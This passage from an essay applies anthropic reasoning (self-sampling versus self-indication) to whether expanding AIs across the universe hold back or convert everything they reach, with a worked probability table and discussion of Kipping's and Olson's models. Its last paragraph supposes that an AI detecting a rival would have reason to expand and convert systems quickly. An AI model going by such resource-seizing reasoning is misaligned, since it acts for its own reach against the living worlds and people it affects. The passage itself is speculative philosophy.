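Philosophers disagree about how to reason from the fact that we exist. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random sample of the observers in our reference class who actually exist. The table of expansion speeds above uses this assumption, with young civilizations as the reference class, and shows that fast conversion leaves the probability of restraint close to 20 per cent. Under the self-indication assumption, we should also consider a universe more probable if it contains more observers like us.

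The self-indication assumption can completely change the result. Suppose life arises more easily in universes where AIs arise, so that these universes would produce 1,000 times as many young civilizations as universes without AIs. Suppose also that if the AIs convert everything they can, only 1 per cent of those young civilizations get to exist.

| Universe | Probability before counting observers | Relative number of young civilizations | Product |
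|---|---|---|---|
| No AIs arose | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AIs arose and hold back | 0.1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| AIs arose and convert | 0.4 | 10 | 4 |

The universe with restrained AIs now has 100 of the 104.5 units, so belief in restraint rises from 20 to about 96 per cent. If all three universes had produced equally many young civilizations before any conversion, it would have risen to 33 per cent, as in the original calculation. The sky is the same in every case, but the answer changes with the rule for counting ourselves and the assumed number of civilizations. We can't find out which rule is right with better telescopes.

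The self-indication assumption favours any hypothesis that allows a great many young civilizations to exist, and restraint is only one of these. If most civilizations destroyed themselves before building an AI, the universe would be just as open to newcomers. Hanson and colleagues cite a 2010 argument by the researcher Katja Grace that, under this assumption, we should expect the great filter to lie ahead of us. A high probability of restraint in the example therefore depends on leaving out such disasters.

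Kipping applies the same assumption to his own model and reaches a different conclusion. He assumes that the number of young civilizations is proportional to the launch rate λ, while the share of space open to them falls as e^(−kλ). The number of observers is then proportional to λe^(−kλ), which is largest when kλ = 1 and waves have filled about 63 per cent of the universe. On this reasoning, we probably live in a universe where conversion is well under way. But civilizations could be plentiful and launches very rare if nearly all AIs hold back, a possibility that Kipping's assumption of proportionality excludes.

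Kipping argues that if nothing suppressed observers, the self-indication assumption would lead us to expect a crowded universe, and we don't see one. But restrained AIs might leave little for us to see, and he acknowledges that searches for signals have covered only a small part of the possibilities. The silence is therefore some evidence against a crowded universe, but it doesn't rule one out.

The usual objection to the self-indication assumption is Bostrom's story of a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have two equally good theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother with an experiment to decide between them, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times more likely. *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* applies this reasoning to the idea that life spreads between stars. Universes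 where this can happen would have a billion times more civilizations, so we probably live in one. Our galaxy should then have many living planets, and either civilizations tend to destroy themselves or many are hiding nearby. The same objection applies here, because these are strong conclusions to draw about the galaxy without observing it.

A civilization might avoid the dispute by asking what to do instead of what to believe. Suppose every young civilization in our position will make the same choice, and the choice turns out well only if AIs hold back. Someone who wanted the best total result for all these civilizations would give more weight to universes that contain more of them, as the self-indication assumption does, while someone who cared only about their own civilization might not. This makes the disagreement easier to understand, but it doesn't give a single probability that AIs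 hold back.

### If astronomers saw an expansion

A single visible expansion would be much more informative than an empty sky. If an AI caused it, the hypothesis that all AIs hold back from expanding would be false. Olson argues that anyone able to fill a galaxy could probably reach others too, so astronomers should be more likely to see a large region of altered galaxies than a single altered galaxy. Searches that examine galaxies one at a time could miss a pattern of small changes across such a region.

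Olson also calculates how detecting another expanding civilization would affect one that was about to expand. If the newcomer sees a rival three billion light years away just starting to expand, the rival has already been expanding for billions of years by the time that light arrives. Almost any plausible detection would reduce the amount of space the newcomer could ever occupy. The rival's distance makes little difference; for a wide range of speeds, the newcomer's final volume differs by less than a factor of two between a rival just outside our supercluster and one eight billion light years away. If two such rivals appeared 90 degrees apart in the sky, and all three civilizations could travel faster than about 76 per cent of light speed, the rivals would eventually block the newcomer in every direction.

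If an AI had left other systems alone because nobody else was taking them, a detection like this would give it a reason to move quickly. An AI that wanted to protect living worlds would have the same reason to send out probes, but could use them to guard those worlds without converting them.
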